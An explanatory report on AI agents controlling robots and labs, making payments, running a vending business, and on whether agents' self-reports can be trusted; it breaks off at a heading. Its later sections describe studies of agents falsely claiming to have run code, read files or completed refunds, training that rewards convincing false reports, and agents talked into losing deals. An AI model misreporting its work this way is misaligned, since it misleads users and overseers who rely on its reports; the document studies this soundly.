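These times mostly measure how fast the model wrote working software. The tasks included connecting to the robot's camera and to its lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light), and detecting the ball in an image. None of these tasks requires the robot to walk. The model also wrote a program for steering the robot by hand, which the researchers confirmed worked, but they didn't time a person using it.

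The model did worse at fetching the ball, the task that gave the project its name. It could move the robot behind the ball and knock the ball towards the starting point, but it couldn't control the ball well enough to bring it back. The volunteers' programs had also failed at this, although people steering the robot by hand could do it with practice, and a researcher with more robotics experience managed to program it. Ilie and colleagues think current models could probably do the same with more time and better supporting software.

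Anyone with enough money could set up something similar, since both the off-the-shelf robot and Claude Code are available to the public. Three runs with one kind of robot show that it can be done, but they are too few to estimate how often it would go wrong. A mistake could be dangerous, since a runaway robot nearly ran into one of the human teams in the first round.

Some models turn camera images and instructions directly into robot movements, whereas in Project Fetch, Claude wrote code that used the robot's existing controls. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026), a review of research up to August 2026, describes three projects that take the direct approach. Google's technical report on Gemini Robotics covers tests on varied handling tasks, unfamiliar objects and additional robot bodies. An earlier system, RT-2, went through 6,000 test trials and handled new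 objects and instructions better than its predecessors. OpenVLA, trained on 970,000 recorded robot episodes, is an open model, so people outside large companies can work with it too.

Zhu and Cai warn against treating such models as independent agents. A model may turn "pick up the cup" into a few seconds of arm movement while a person or a separate program chooses the task, sets the safety limits and decides whether the attempt succeeded. A video of a robot arm following an instruction doesn't show which of these steps an AI system handled.

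### Laboratories that run on software

OpenAI connected GPT-5 to a Boston laboratory owned by the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. Robots there carry out experiments sent as software instructions. The aim was to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which produces proteins in a mixture of cell contents instead of in living cells. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the cycle of experiments in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*.

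1. GPT-5 designed experiments for a plastic plate with 384 small wells. Each plate tested 78 different mixtures, with four copies of each.
2. A program checked every design against the available ingredients, the permitted volumes and the layout of the plate. It rejected designs that the machines couldn't run.
3. Software converted the approved designs into instructions for the instruments, using procedures that Ginkgo's staff had written.
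4. The robots mixed the ingredients, kept the plates at the right conditions and measured the glow of a fluorescent test protein.
5. The measurements went back to GPT-5, which designed the next round.

People prepared the ingredients and loaded and unloaded the machines. They also improved the cell extract and the DNA between rounds, and bought extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested. From the fourth round on, they gave the model internet access, data analysis tools and a new paper reporting the best previous result.

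OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports more than 36,000 reactions on 580 plates. The paper also gives those totals, but it lists 480 plates and 29,527 mixtures for the six rounds. Its plate counts for each round add up to 480, so 480 is the safer figure for what GPT-5 designed.

The best mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the best published result of $698. The $422 figure comes from tests the team ran by hand, in 2-millilitre tubes, to recheck the best mixtures from the fourth round. The comparison is also based on only one protein. When the team tried another of its best mixtures on twelve other proteins, a standard laboratory test clearly showed six of them, and a second test detected nine. The experiment is good evidence that a model can direct thousands of real reactions, but weaker evidence that the model alone achieved the 40%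 reduction, since people changed the materials and the model's tools along the way.

Smith and colleagues found basic design errors in two of the 480 plates. In one, GPT-5 exceeded the permitted volume. In the other, its code converted units incorrectly, so every well contained only two sugars and produced no protein. The robots carried out the faulty design as written, and the team discovered the mistake from the measurements. The error rate of under 1% covers only the designs that reached the robots. GPT-5's own error rate was higher, because some of its designs failed the automatic check, and the team requested twice as many as it needed to make up for this.

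Anyone can order standard experiments, though not that exact arrangement. According to Ginkgo Bioworks, its Cloud Lab gives scientists remote access to more than 70 instruments. Its *Full API Reference for AI Agents* lists services that an agent can order directly. Testing whether a cell-free mixture can produce a given protein costs $39 per sample and takes up to ten days. The laboratory will also grow a small picture in fluorescent bacteria and supply photographs of it for $25.

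When an agent places such an order, the API returns the word "success" and a link to a checkout page. No experiment has begun at that point, because someone still has to pay. An agent could truthfully report that the order succeeded, and a user could easily think the laboratory had started work. The test results or photographs would be evidence that it had.

### A common connection for machines

Ginkgo's laboratory already had software that coordinated its instruments. In many laboratories and factories, each device comes with its own program, and connecting the devices takes weeks or months. Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard research preview* presents a shared format meant to cut that time to hours or minutes. *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard for scientists* (Forlini, 2026) describes the standard, which dates from 27 August 2026, as Anthropic's first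 move into physical AI.

The Model Hardware Standard (MHS) gives each device a driver, a small program that translates simple commands such as "get temperature" and "set temperature" into the device's own language. The driver produces a file for the agent that lists what the device can measure, what it can adjust and which safety limits apply. The agent can use the device through MCP, typed commands or code. MHS works only with equipment that has a programmable interface. For now, laboratories and manufacturers have to apply for access, but Anthropic plans to make the standard open source.

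Anthropic's partners report early results. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran a type of drug-dose experiment about three times faster with an agent coordinating the instruments. At QuEra, a quantum computing company, an agent wrote a control program that returns a laser to its required frequency 99.3% of the time without human help. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude adjusted a laser step by step, then wrote a script that could align it without further reasoning by the model. A claim that "the AI runs the laser" may therefore mean that a model makes each adjustment, or that ordinary code a model wrote earlier does.

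In one reported failure, Claude treated errors caused by foam in protein samples as software bugs, and researchers at the drug company Genentech had to guide it to recognise the cause. Zhu and Cai note that Anthropic and the participating laboratories supplied the demonstrations, and that there was no independent testing programme. They regard MHS as a proposal for connecting machines, and point out that a driver can't check whether the safety limits someone typed into it are correct.

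Independent research on laboratory agents has produced similar findings. Zhu and Cai describe Coscientist, a system based on GPT-4 that planned and ran chemistry experiments with partial autonomy across six tasks. They also cite a 2025 study of agents operating an atomic-force microscope, which maps a surface with a very fine tip. Models that answered questions about the subject well did not reliably run the instrument well, and some departed from their instructions, which the researchers called "sleepwalking". A model's ability to answer questions is therefore poor evidence that it can operate a machine, and a record of the instructions doesn't prove what the machine did.

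To check physical work, Zhu and Cai look for separate sensors, calibrated measurements and human inspection. They add that a sensor with a calibration fault can return a plausible but wrong number. Readings from two instruments that share no parts are therefore better evidence than two readings from the same instrument.

### Hired people and industrial plants

An agent without a suitable machine could post a task online and hire a person to put up a notice, collect a parcel or photograph a shop front. This is the least direct route, since the person decides whether and how to do the work. Zhu and Cai argue that marketplaces where agents hire people need spending limits and rules on prohibited tasks.

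The evidence in such a case has to cover both the hiring and the work. A task record can show that the agent posted the job and someone accepted it. A photograph from the worker may be old or show another place, and the worker may have an incentive to claim payment for an unfinished job. An open listing is evidence only that an agent, or someone using its account, offered the job.

Industrial control systems are the computers that open valves, run pumps and switch power in factories and utilities. The closest documented cases involve factory equipment whose owners chose to connect it. According to Anthropic, Doosan Robotics is testing the MHS standard with its robotic arms, including for quality checks, and Universal Robots plans to support it. These manufacturers' tests and plans are not evidence that a publicly available agent can reach a power station or a waterworks. Zhu and Cai's account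 of physical systems mostly covers robots and laboratories, so it doesn't settle the question either way.

Anyone checking a claim about an attack on a plant also has to separate what the agent did from what a person using AI did. Someone who changes a setting on a chatbot's advice has operated the plant themselves. If the model's tool call led to the command, the agent took part in the operation, whoever gave it the goal. The plant's log could show that the setting changed, and a separate sensor could show whether a valve moved, but identifying the model would also require a matching record from the agent.

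## Can an agent spend or move money?

Ginkgo's laboratory accepts orders from agents, but it returns a checkout page because someone still has to pay. Card networks, AI companies and a cryptocurrency exchange have built ways for an agent to make the payment itself. In the main consumer products, a person still approves each payment.

### Four financial powers

An agent with read-only access to an account can see balances, invoices or past orders but cannot move money. With a confirmed checkout, the agent chooses the goods and fills in the order, and a person approves the payment. With limited spending, the agent pays without asking, within preset limits on the amount, the period or the category of goods. An agent with free movement of funds can send anyone any amount up to the account balance.

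An agent's credential determines how it can spend or move money, whatever the user told it to do. If a user tells an agent to spend no more than $50 but gives it a card with a $5,000 limit, the agent can still spend $5,000. The $50 limit is only a written instruction, which the model may misread or a stranger's web page may override. A spending limit is dependable only if the bank, card network or wallet software enforces it.

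Most consumer products offer a confirmed checkout, in which the user approves a purchase before the agent completes it. ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched on 13 November 2026, requires approval for every purchase and works through "dots", the personal agents OpenAI unveiled in late September. Meta's personal agent, Muse, also asks the user for approval before completing a purchase, according to The Paypers' *Meta launches Muse AI agent with Stripe link checkout*. OpenAI's discontinued agent, Operator, stopped earlier, leaving the user to type in the payment details once it had found the product, according to BGR's 2025 article *AI Agents Like ChatGPT Will Soon Shop For You*.

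BGR also described Mastercard Agent Pay, which Mastercard announced that year. Users would set an agent's purchase limits and allowed categories, and the network might still require a fingerprint or face scan if a payment looked unusual. Mastercard has since announced a version for businesses. In an example from Fortune (2026), a coffee shop authorises an agent to buy services from web and advertising companies for a launch campaign.

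OpenAI plans to allow limited spending by agents but has not yet done so. It expects users will eventually approve purchases in advance by setting limits, categories or time periods, and Axios' *Visa plugs OpenAI into payments infrastructure* (2026) mentions that Codex could one day buy computing services this way. Visa told Fortune in June 2026 that it expected people to approve most agent purchases at first.

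Cryptocurrency is the easiest way to let an agent move money freely, because anyone who holds a wallet's signing key can spend the funds in it.

It is less clear how far agents can act on bank accounts. Muse uses technology from Plaid, a company that links people's financial accounts to apps. According to Inc. Russia, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said Plaid had never seen such activity through its connector in any other service. That suggests many users are willing to link an account, but it doesn't show that Muse can transfer money between accounts or trade shares, each of which would need its own permission.

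### Which services are live?

OpenAI has already withdrawn Instant Checkout, which let people in the United States buy from Etsy sellers without leaving ChatGPT. In *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), OpenAI promised that more than a million Shopify merchants would follow. The feature ran on the Agentic Commerce Protocol, an open standard that Stripe developed with OpenAI. Vaughn writes in Forkast that the feature launched on 29 September 2025 and was gone by 4 March 2026.

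After suspending Instant Checkout, OpenAI expanded the protocol behind it to help people find and compare products, and ChatGPT now links them directly to the shops, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI expands e-commerce search tool following Instant Checkout suspension*. A screenshot from January 2026 of a purchase inside ChatGPT may therefore be genuine even though nobody can now repeat the purchase in the same way.

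| Service | Status in November 2026 | Who can use it | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant Checkout | Withdrawn by March 2026 | Nobody; formerly ChatGPT users in the US | Confirmed checkout |
| ChatGPT Wallet | Rolling out since 13 November 2026 | Adult ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the US with eligible US cards | Confirmed checkout |
| Muse, paying through Stripe's Link | Live since 8 September 2026 | People in the US and Canada | Confirmed checkout |
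| Mastercard Agent Pay | Announced in 2025, first reported purchase that September | Cardholders whose agent and bank support it | Limited spending |
| x402 stablecoin payments | Live since May 2025 | Anyone with a compatible wallet | Limited spending or free movement, depending on the wallet |

Announcements tend to describe a much wider reach than the products have. When Visa and OpenAI announced their partnership in June 2026, they described agents paying at more than 175 million merchant locations. The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay* reported that the partnership had no product, price or launch date yet. The wallet that followed five months later is open to one tier of subscribers in one country.

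Users can also add a payment service from another company. MoonPay, a payments firm, planned to launch a wallet called PayBox for Claude and ChatGPT users on 28 July 2026. Fortune (2026) lists flights, restaurant reservations and shopping on Amazon among the intended uses. So a claim that "Claude bought a plane ticket" may refer to a purchase through a wallet that Anthropic neither made nor runs.

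Shops can refuse agents even when the user has authorised the payment. Amazon blocked Muse on 21 September 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta’s viral AI agent can now book travel and shop for you* (2026), Amazon alleged that Muse appeared to capture and store customers' login details and didn't identify itself as an AI agent. Meta had said in its launch announcement that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. Both statements could be true, since Meta could store a password where the model can't read it. United Airlines has also said that it would block agents from its booking systems, according to UA.News' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for purchases via AI agents*. Shopify, by contrast, announced that Muse would be able to pay in all of its merchants' shops.

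### One card purchase, from approval to refund

Suppose a ChatGPT Pro subscriber asks their dot to buy headphones for $120. The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments* describes most of the steps in such a purchase, and the later ones work as they do for any other card payment.

1. The user saves a card in the wallet. They have to do this only once.
2. The agent finds the headphones and prepares the order. The user then sees the items, the total and the chosen card.
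3. The user approves the purchase with a face scan, a fingerprint or a similar check. This creates a record of what they authorised the agent to buy.
4. The card network issues a payment token, which is a stand-in card number with its own security code and expiry date. Anews' *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT Wallet to enable purchases through AI agents* (2026) adds that each token is specific to one transaction. Neither the agent nor the shop receives the real card number.
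5. The shop sends the token and the amount to its payment processor, as it would with an ordinary card. Fraud-screening software may reject the payment here.
6. The bank that issued the card approves or declines the charge. Approval sets $120 aside, but the shop doesn't have the money yet.
7. The shop claims the payment and the banks settle it, often a day or more later. The charge lands on the user's real card.
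8. If the headphones are faulty, the user can return them to the shop or, in eligible cases, dispute the charge.

The user's last step is to approve the purchase, but CIOL's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Lets AI Agents Make Purchases* reports that the merchant must still confirm the order.

Purchases may fail fairly often at first, even after the user approves them, because shops have spent years tuning their defences to stop automated buyers. Help Net Security's *ChatGPT Wallet lets agents pay without seeing your card number* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that fraud systems may flag legitimate agent purchases, which are then declined or cancelled. OpenAI is asking merchants to recognise Web Bot Auth, in which a bot signs its requests so that the website can verify who runs the bot.

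Instant Checkout had handled the card differently. The buyer saved a payment method in ChatGPT, and OpenAI passed the details securely to the merchant or its payment company, which processed the order like any other, according to OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*. Only payment companies and merchants certified to the card industry's highest security level could connect directly, but others could use a token from Stripe. ChatGPT Wallet's tokens work in shops' existing checkout pages, so a shop doesn't need to adopt the protocol to accept them.

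If the connection drops after an agent sends an order, the agent can't tell whether it arrived and may send it again. OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production* has merchants test for this before they go live. Each request carries a unique key. If the same request arrives again with the same key, the merchant's system must return the original result instead of creating another order. If the key is the same but the details have changed, it must return an error. Two identical payment requests in a transcript therefore don't prove that the buyer paid twice.

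A refund also takes several stages. OpenAI tells people who cancel a subscription that it processes refunds in five to seven business days, and that the money may not be available yet when it finishes, because the bank needs time too. A refund from a shop can be delayed in the same way.

### One stablecoin payment

Card payments suit retail purchases, such as headphones, better than they suit the small purchases that software makes from other software. The fee on a 3-cent payment could exceed the payment itself. *SoK* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), a review of payments between agents, adds that the card network has to authorise each purchase separately. In May 2025 Coinbase, which runs a large cryptocurrency exchange, introduced x402, a payment protocol that avoids both problems.

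Suppose an agent needs a weather forecast that costs 2 cents.

1. The agent's software asks the seller's server for the forecast.
2. The server replies with the code 402, "Payment Required", along with the price, the accepted currency and the address to pay. The web's HTTP standard had reserved this code in 1997 for future use.
3. The agent's wallet signs a permission to transfer 2 cents in USDC, a stablecoin, meaning a digital token designed to keep the value of one dollar. The wallet signs with a secret key.
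4. A company called a facilitator submits the signed permission to a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and may cover the network's fee.
5. The ledger records the transfer, and the server sends the forecast.

The buyer needs no account with the seller and no human approval, according to FintecDaily's *1.38 亿笔链上支付之后，AI Agent 到底在买什么？* (2026). The wallet's key replaces the password, card and bank identity check used elsewhere. Anyone who copies the key can pay from the wallet, and the ledger will accept their payments just as it accepted the agent's.

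Owners can restrict what an agent's wallet may do. Zhang and colleagues describe wallets that check each payment against a program before releasing money, with limits on the amount, the rate of spending or the running total. Another method gives the agent an allowance from someone else's funds. A user can get a similar result by putting $20 in a separate wallet and giving the agent its key, because the agent can lose only that $20.

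Getting the money back is much harder than with a card. Nobody can delete an entry from the ledger, and there is no card issuer to hear a dispute, so the recipient has to agree to send a new payment back. Zhang and colleagues list two related weaknesses. The payment or the service may go through without the other, for example when the seller's server takes the 2 cents and then crashes. An agent may also misuse a valid permission and still pass every technical check, such as by paying a dishonest seller an amount within its limit.

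### How much do agents spend?

Meta has published the largest figures for consumers. Marketing Brew's *Meta’s Muse is popular, but personal agents still face barriers to adoption* reports that Zuckerberg gave investors usage figures on 21 October 2026, about six weeks after Muse's launch. He said more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had used it, and about a quarter of them used it daily. More than 25% had used it for shopping, and the average purchase was over $200.

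That 25% is a share of weekly active users, not of everyone who ever tried Muse, according to ASCII.jp's *メタが赤字覚悟で「Muse」を広める理由*. The average includes travel bookings, so a few flights can raise it a lot. In these reports, Zuckerberg doesn't give the number of purchases, so readers can't calculate the total from them. Meta plans to charge businesses a commission on purchases through Muse, which gives it a reason to present the figures favourably. The figures still make it very likely that many people have bought something through an agent.

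Other companies report much less. Bookings through AI agents were not yet a significant part of the 4.06 billion trips and orders Uber handled in the third quarter of 2026, according to Expansión's *¿Una IA puede pedir un Uber por ti?* (2026). Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, acknowledged that adoption was still at an early stage. Marketing Brew also cites a survey by the software company Feedvisor in which 10% of consumers said they had used ChatGPT to make a purchase. Some of them may have followed a link from ChatGPT and paid on the shop's website themselves.

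Stablecoin payments are far more numerous and far smaller. FintecDaily reports that Chainalysis, a company that analyses blockchain data, counted more than 165 million x402 payments up to September 2026, including 138 million on Base, a blockchain that belongs to Coinbase. The 165 million payments were worth just over $50 million, and about 87% were for 10 cents or less. Agents most often paid to use AI models.

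The average payment comes to about 30 cents, so a minority of larger payments must account for most of the money. If the 87% holds for all 165 million payments, the small ones can have been worth at most

$$0.87 \times 165 \text{ million} \times 0.10 \text{ dollars} \approx 14.4 \text{ million dollars}$$

The remaining 13% of payments then accounted for more than 70% of the value. For comparison, 250,000 Muse purchases at $200 each would equal the total value moved through x402 since it began.

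The counts are doubtful. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026) found that Coinbase's facilitator alone handled 77 million payments worth $26.9 million between 1 October and 26 December 2025. That is nearly half of Chainalysis's total, in less than three months. Either activity fell sharply in 2026 or the two counts include different things. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, July 2026) refers to hundreds of millions of settlements, more than Chainalysis counted two months later, so differing definitions explain at least some of the gap.

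Ling and colleagues also argue that the number of payments can't measure adoption, because an interested party can inflate it almost for free. Someone with two wallets can send the same dollar back and forth thousands of times while the facilitator covers the network's fees, and the blockchain doesn't identify who controls a payment.

Researchers can't even pick out x402 payments with certainty. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) explains that an x402 payment leaves the same two entries on the ledger as any other USDC transfer that the owner authorised with a signature, a general method that other programs use as well. Counting those pairs therefore gives an upper bound:

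$$N_{\text{chosen by an AI}} \le N_{\text{x402}} \le N_{\text{matching transfers}}$$

The first inequality matters at least as much, since an ordinary script can pay through x402 without an AI model. A developer might write a program that buys a weather forecast every hour. Its payments would look the same on the ledger as those of an agent that decided it needed a forecast.

### A shop run by Claude

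Project Vend is the most detailed public account of an AI model running a small business. Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that builds tests for AI agents, gave a model called Claudius control of a vending business in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the first phase, which Anthropic described in June 2025, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7. Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes its instructions to make a profit by stocking popular products from wholesalers, and the warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. It could search the web, keep notes, talk to customers over the office chat and set prices.

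Claudius lost money. Staff persuaded it to sell goods, including tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss.

For the second phase, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and added tools for tracking customers and orders. Claudius could now always see what it had paid for each item and could browse suppliers' websites. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) states that Claudius still had no access to a payment interface, so it had to check with a human before every purchase. It could create payment links to collect money from customers.

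Claudius had roughly the same power to buy as an agent using confirmed checkout. It still lost money because it could also set prices, offer discounts and give goods away. An agent can lose its owner's money without being able to pay anyone, and a spending limit doesn't stop it from selling an item for less than the item cost.

The business largely stopped having weeks with a negative profit margin and expanded to four machines in San Francisco, New York and London. Anthropic attributes much of this improvement to a simple procedure that made Claudius check prices and delivery times before answering a request.

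A second agent, Seymour Cash, acted as Claudius's chief executive and was supposed to keep it disciplined. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Cash refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers and approved about eight times as many. Anthropic suspects that the shop made money despite Cash, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses.

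Cash also made an arithmetic error. In one message, it gave a quarterly revenue target of $15,000, revenue so far of $2,649.20 and a gap of $12,287.25. The gap should have been $12,350.80.

Anthropic's staff spent months trying to trick the agents. Both agents were ready to sign a $260 contract to buy 400 pounds of onions at a price fixed in advance, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius tried to hire a staff member as a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Other employees tried to buy gold bars for less than the market price. Anthropic later handed Claudius over to Wall Street Journal reporters, who found ways to get goods for free.

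These results come from one small business whose customers enjoyed the game. People delivered the goods, stocked the shelves and rescued the agents from bad deals, so the profits don't show that Claude could have run the shop alone. The models are also more than a year old. The failures still show a particular weakness, which is that people could get free goods from Claudius by persuading it, without breaking into anything. Anthropic attributes this weakness to training that makes models eager to help.

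A product that asks for approval gives the user a chance to catch a bad purchase, especially when the error is visible on the screen, such as the wrong item or a surprising total. Approval helps less against a dishonest shop that offers the right item at a believable price. Even then, a token valid for a single purchase limits the loss to that purchase, unlike a card number.

### What each payment record proves

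Every stage of a payment leaves its own record, and people often mistake a record from one stage for proof of a later one.

| Record | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The user's approval in the wallet | Someone passed the security check for these items at this price | Whether the shop took the order |
| A payment token | The card network issued a stand-in number | Whether anyone charged it |
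| The bank's authorisation | The bank agreed to the charge | Whether the shop collected the money |
| The shop's order confirmation | The shop accepted the order | Whether the goods arrived |
| A settled charge on the bank statement | The shop received the money | Whether an agent or a person placed the order |
| A refund notice | The shop started to return the money | Whether the money has arrived |
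| A blockchain entry | Someone used the wallet's key to authorise a transfer, and the money moved | Who controlled the key, what they bought and whether an AI was involved |

A card charge can be authorised without ever being settled. Hotels, for example, often reserve a deposit on a guest's card and never collect it. A bank's phone alert may appear at the authorisation stage, so a screenshot of one does not prove that an agent spent the money. The statement a week later is much more useful evidence.

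A settled charge proves that a payment was made but gives little evidence of who or what made it. Some of the new schemes provide better evidence. Visa ties each token to a specific agent, so a charge on that token links the payment to the agent, which an ordinary card number can't do. A shop that verifies signed requests through Web Bot Auth can also record which company's bot placed the order.

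The shop's record of the visitor's network address is less reliable. ASCII.jp describes an analysis by Peter James, who found that Muse's browser contains a mechanism for routing its traffic through home internet connections. If the agent used it, the shop would record a home connection's address even though the agent was running in a data centre, so such an address doesn't rule out an agent.

Most of the useful evidence about a blockchain payment lies outside the blockchain. The ledger records the transfer, but not the request for the forecast or the seller's reply, which pass between the two computers. To show that an AI agent chose to pay, an investigator would need the agent's transcript, with a tool call that matches the amount, recipient and time, and the seller's log of the same request. The investigator would also need to know who else had the key, because anyone with a copy could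 have made the payment while the agent was running.

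## Can an agent's own report of its actions be trusted?

An agent's report isn't enough to show that it made a payment, sent an email or broke into a system. A model can write "I have sent the payment" whether or not any money moved. In recent tests, agents that left work unfinished usually didn't report it. An agent's report is still worth reading because it can point to records that others can check.

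### The same sentence, true and false

Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a plumber's $90 invoice, and the agent finishes with "I have sent the payment." The transcript could contain any of the following.

| Tool call | Reply from the payment service | Is the closing message true? |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $90 to the plumber | Accepted, with a reference number | Very probably, and the bank statement can confirm it |
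| Pay $90 to the plumber | Error: no linked account | No, the tool failed |
| Pay $90 to the plumber | Saved, waiting for the user's approval | Not yet, the model misread the reply |
| None | None | No, unless the payment went out some other way |

To tell these cases apart, a user needs the transcript as well as the closing message. If the report is true, the transcript has a tool call and a matching reply from outside the model. Microsoft's test of published tools found that a tool can also fail without flagging an error. The model may then mistake the reply for a success.

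In the last row, the agent may have had no payment tool, or it may have had one and never called it. Either way, the model wrote the usual ending to a conversation about paying an invoice, and nothing in the process of writing text prevents that.

### Why training can reward false reports

The best-known early case involved OpenAI's o3 model, which claimed to have run code that it had no means of running. Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, reported this in April 2025 in *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*, by Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues.

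*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI attributes o3's false claims to its training, in which graders scored the model's attempts at many tasks and rewarded those that looked successful. If a grader can't tell finished work from a convincing description of it, the model gets the same reward for either, and the description takes less effort. Admitting that half the work is missing may even score lower than falsely claiming to have done it all.

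Smyth and colleagues offer a second explanation. If the training tasks were short and easy, the model may always have done the work it reported, so it never learned that doing the work and reporting it are different. False reports would appear only later, on long or tedious jobs. The researchers didn't test either explanation.

OpenAI tried to correct o3 by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. In Smyth's tests, OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 models still falsely claimed to have completed 48.4% of the reviews they left incomplete. No one has published results for the same models without this correction, so it may have helped.

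### How often do agents overstate their work?

*MCAIR* (2026), a paper on detecting false completion reports, defines them by comparing two yes-or-no judgements. In slightly simplified notation, a report is false when

$$\phi_{\text{report}} > \phi_{\text{exec}}$$

Here $\phi_{\text{report}}$ is 1 if the final report claims that the agent completed the task and 0 otherwise, and $\phi_{\text{exec}}$ is 1 if the agent did complete it and 0 otherwise. The opposite error, $\phi_{\text{exec}} > \phi_{\text{report}}$, occurs when an agent completes the task but doesn't claim to have done so. Applying the definition doesn't require judging whether the model meant to deceive anyone. The definition is also all-or-nothing, so an agent that updates 14 of 15 files and reports all 15 counts the same as one that updates none and reports all 15.

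Smyth and colleagues measured whether agents had read the files they said they had read. They wrote five tasks, including checking a billing service for security problems and reviewing a collection of mathematical proofs. Twelve models worked on the tasks in a closed environment, using coding software such as Claude Code and Codex. Each model did each task 20 times, except for three tasks that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused, for a total of 1,140 runs.

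The researchers counted a file as read if a tool result contained even one line found only in that file. By this generous standard, agents still missed at least one file in 774 runs (67.9%). Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared each agent's final message and written report with the list of unread files. The table gives the results for six of the twelve models.

| Model | Incomplete runs | Falsely claimed a full review | Didn't mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
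|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 73.6% | 1.9% | 24.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 59.0% | 0% | 41.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 57.6% | 37.3% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 of 40 | 55.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 51.7% | 13.3% | 35.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 of 100 | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |

Across all twelve models, agents falsely claimed a full review in 409 of the incomplete runs and did not say the review was incomplete in another 213. Together these make up 80.4% of the incomplete runs and 54.6% of all runs. The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened every file.

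Splitting up the work didn't make the reports more honest. In a separate experiment with six models, the researchers required some agents to hand parts of the job to other agents, called subagents. More runs covered every file, but when a review was still incomplete, the final report didn't disclose this in 83% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

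These rates are high partly because the researchers chose long reviews with scattered evidence, as simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made its results look worse. The agents only read files, and an agent that skips a file may be much less likely to falsely report a bank transfer, so the 80.4% should not be applied to payments or emails.

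Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied tasks closer to those. The main data are 9,876 conversations from τ²-Bench, the simulated customer service test, in which eight models handled flight changes, returns and phone problems. After each conversation, a program checks whether the records ended up as the task required. In one failure, an airline agent told a customer it had processed a $686 refund, but the database had no record of it.

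The agents failed 1,730 times, and Advani classed 616 of those failures (36%, or 6.2% of all conversations) as false successes, in which the agent claimed to have completed an action. False successes ranged from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. It tended to reason that the action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

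The 616 is an estimate because Advani sorted the closing messages by searching for phrases such as "has been cancelled". People who checked 200 of the messages agreed with the sorting 91.5% of the time. An agent could also fail the task as a whole and still correctly report the one action it mentioned.

Agents falsely reported success in only 3% of failures in the phone-support tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, compared with 45% to 48% in the airline and shop tasks. This suggests that an independent check discourages false reports, though Advani cautions that the phone tasks also differed in other ways.

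Asking a second model whether the first one succeeded worked badly. Advani gave five models the conversations and measured how well each separated false successes from real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. None scored above 0.65, even when Advani told some of them exactly what the task required. They tended to judge a conversation successful if its closing message was confident, whereas the database check did not depend on wording. A simple program that looks at word patterns scored 0.83, but when it flagged one in ten conversations, half of those flags were false alarms. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so newer models may do better.

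Companies' own tests can give more favourable results. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, gives a dishonest-summary rate of 4.6% for coding work, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. In this kind of test, the model summarises a prepared transcript that contains failures. That is easier than noticing which files it never opened during a long job of its own, which may explain why Fable 5 did so much worse in Smyth's tests.

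Anthropic also reviewed how Mythos 5 behaved in everyday work at the company. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), an article about the same system card, describes six recurring kinds of failure from 886 internal sessions, including skipping checks that took almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts.

Reports from users show that the problem also occurs outside tests. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of users' accounts of agents going wrong, found 679 reports (10.3%) in which an agent misstated what it had done. In one, the agent said it had updated 15 files, but the user later found that one had not changed. Another 204 reports (3.1%) described agents that were wrong about their own tools, such as whether they could send an email. These percentages are shares of reported problems, so a user can't use them to estimate how likely an agent's next report is to be false.

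Several models in these studies already have successors. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 and three new Gemini 4 models among that month's releases. Anthropic claims that Fable 5.2 performed as well as or better than the company's recent models on most alignment measures, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol, an earlier model, in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Both statements cover many kinds of behaviour, so neither gives a rate of false reports.

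### The hackers who had to check Claude's claims

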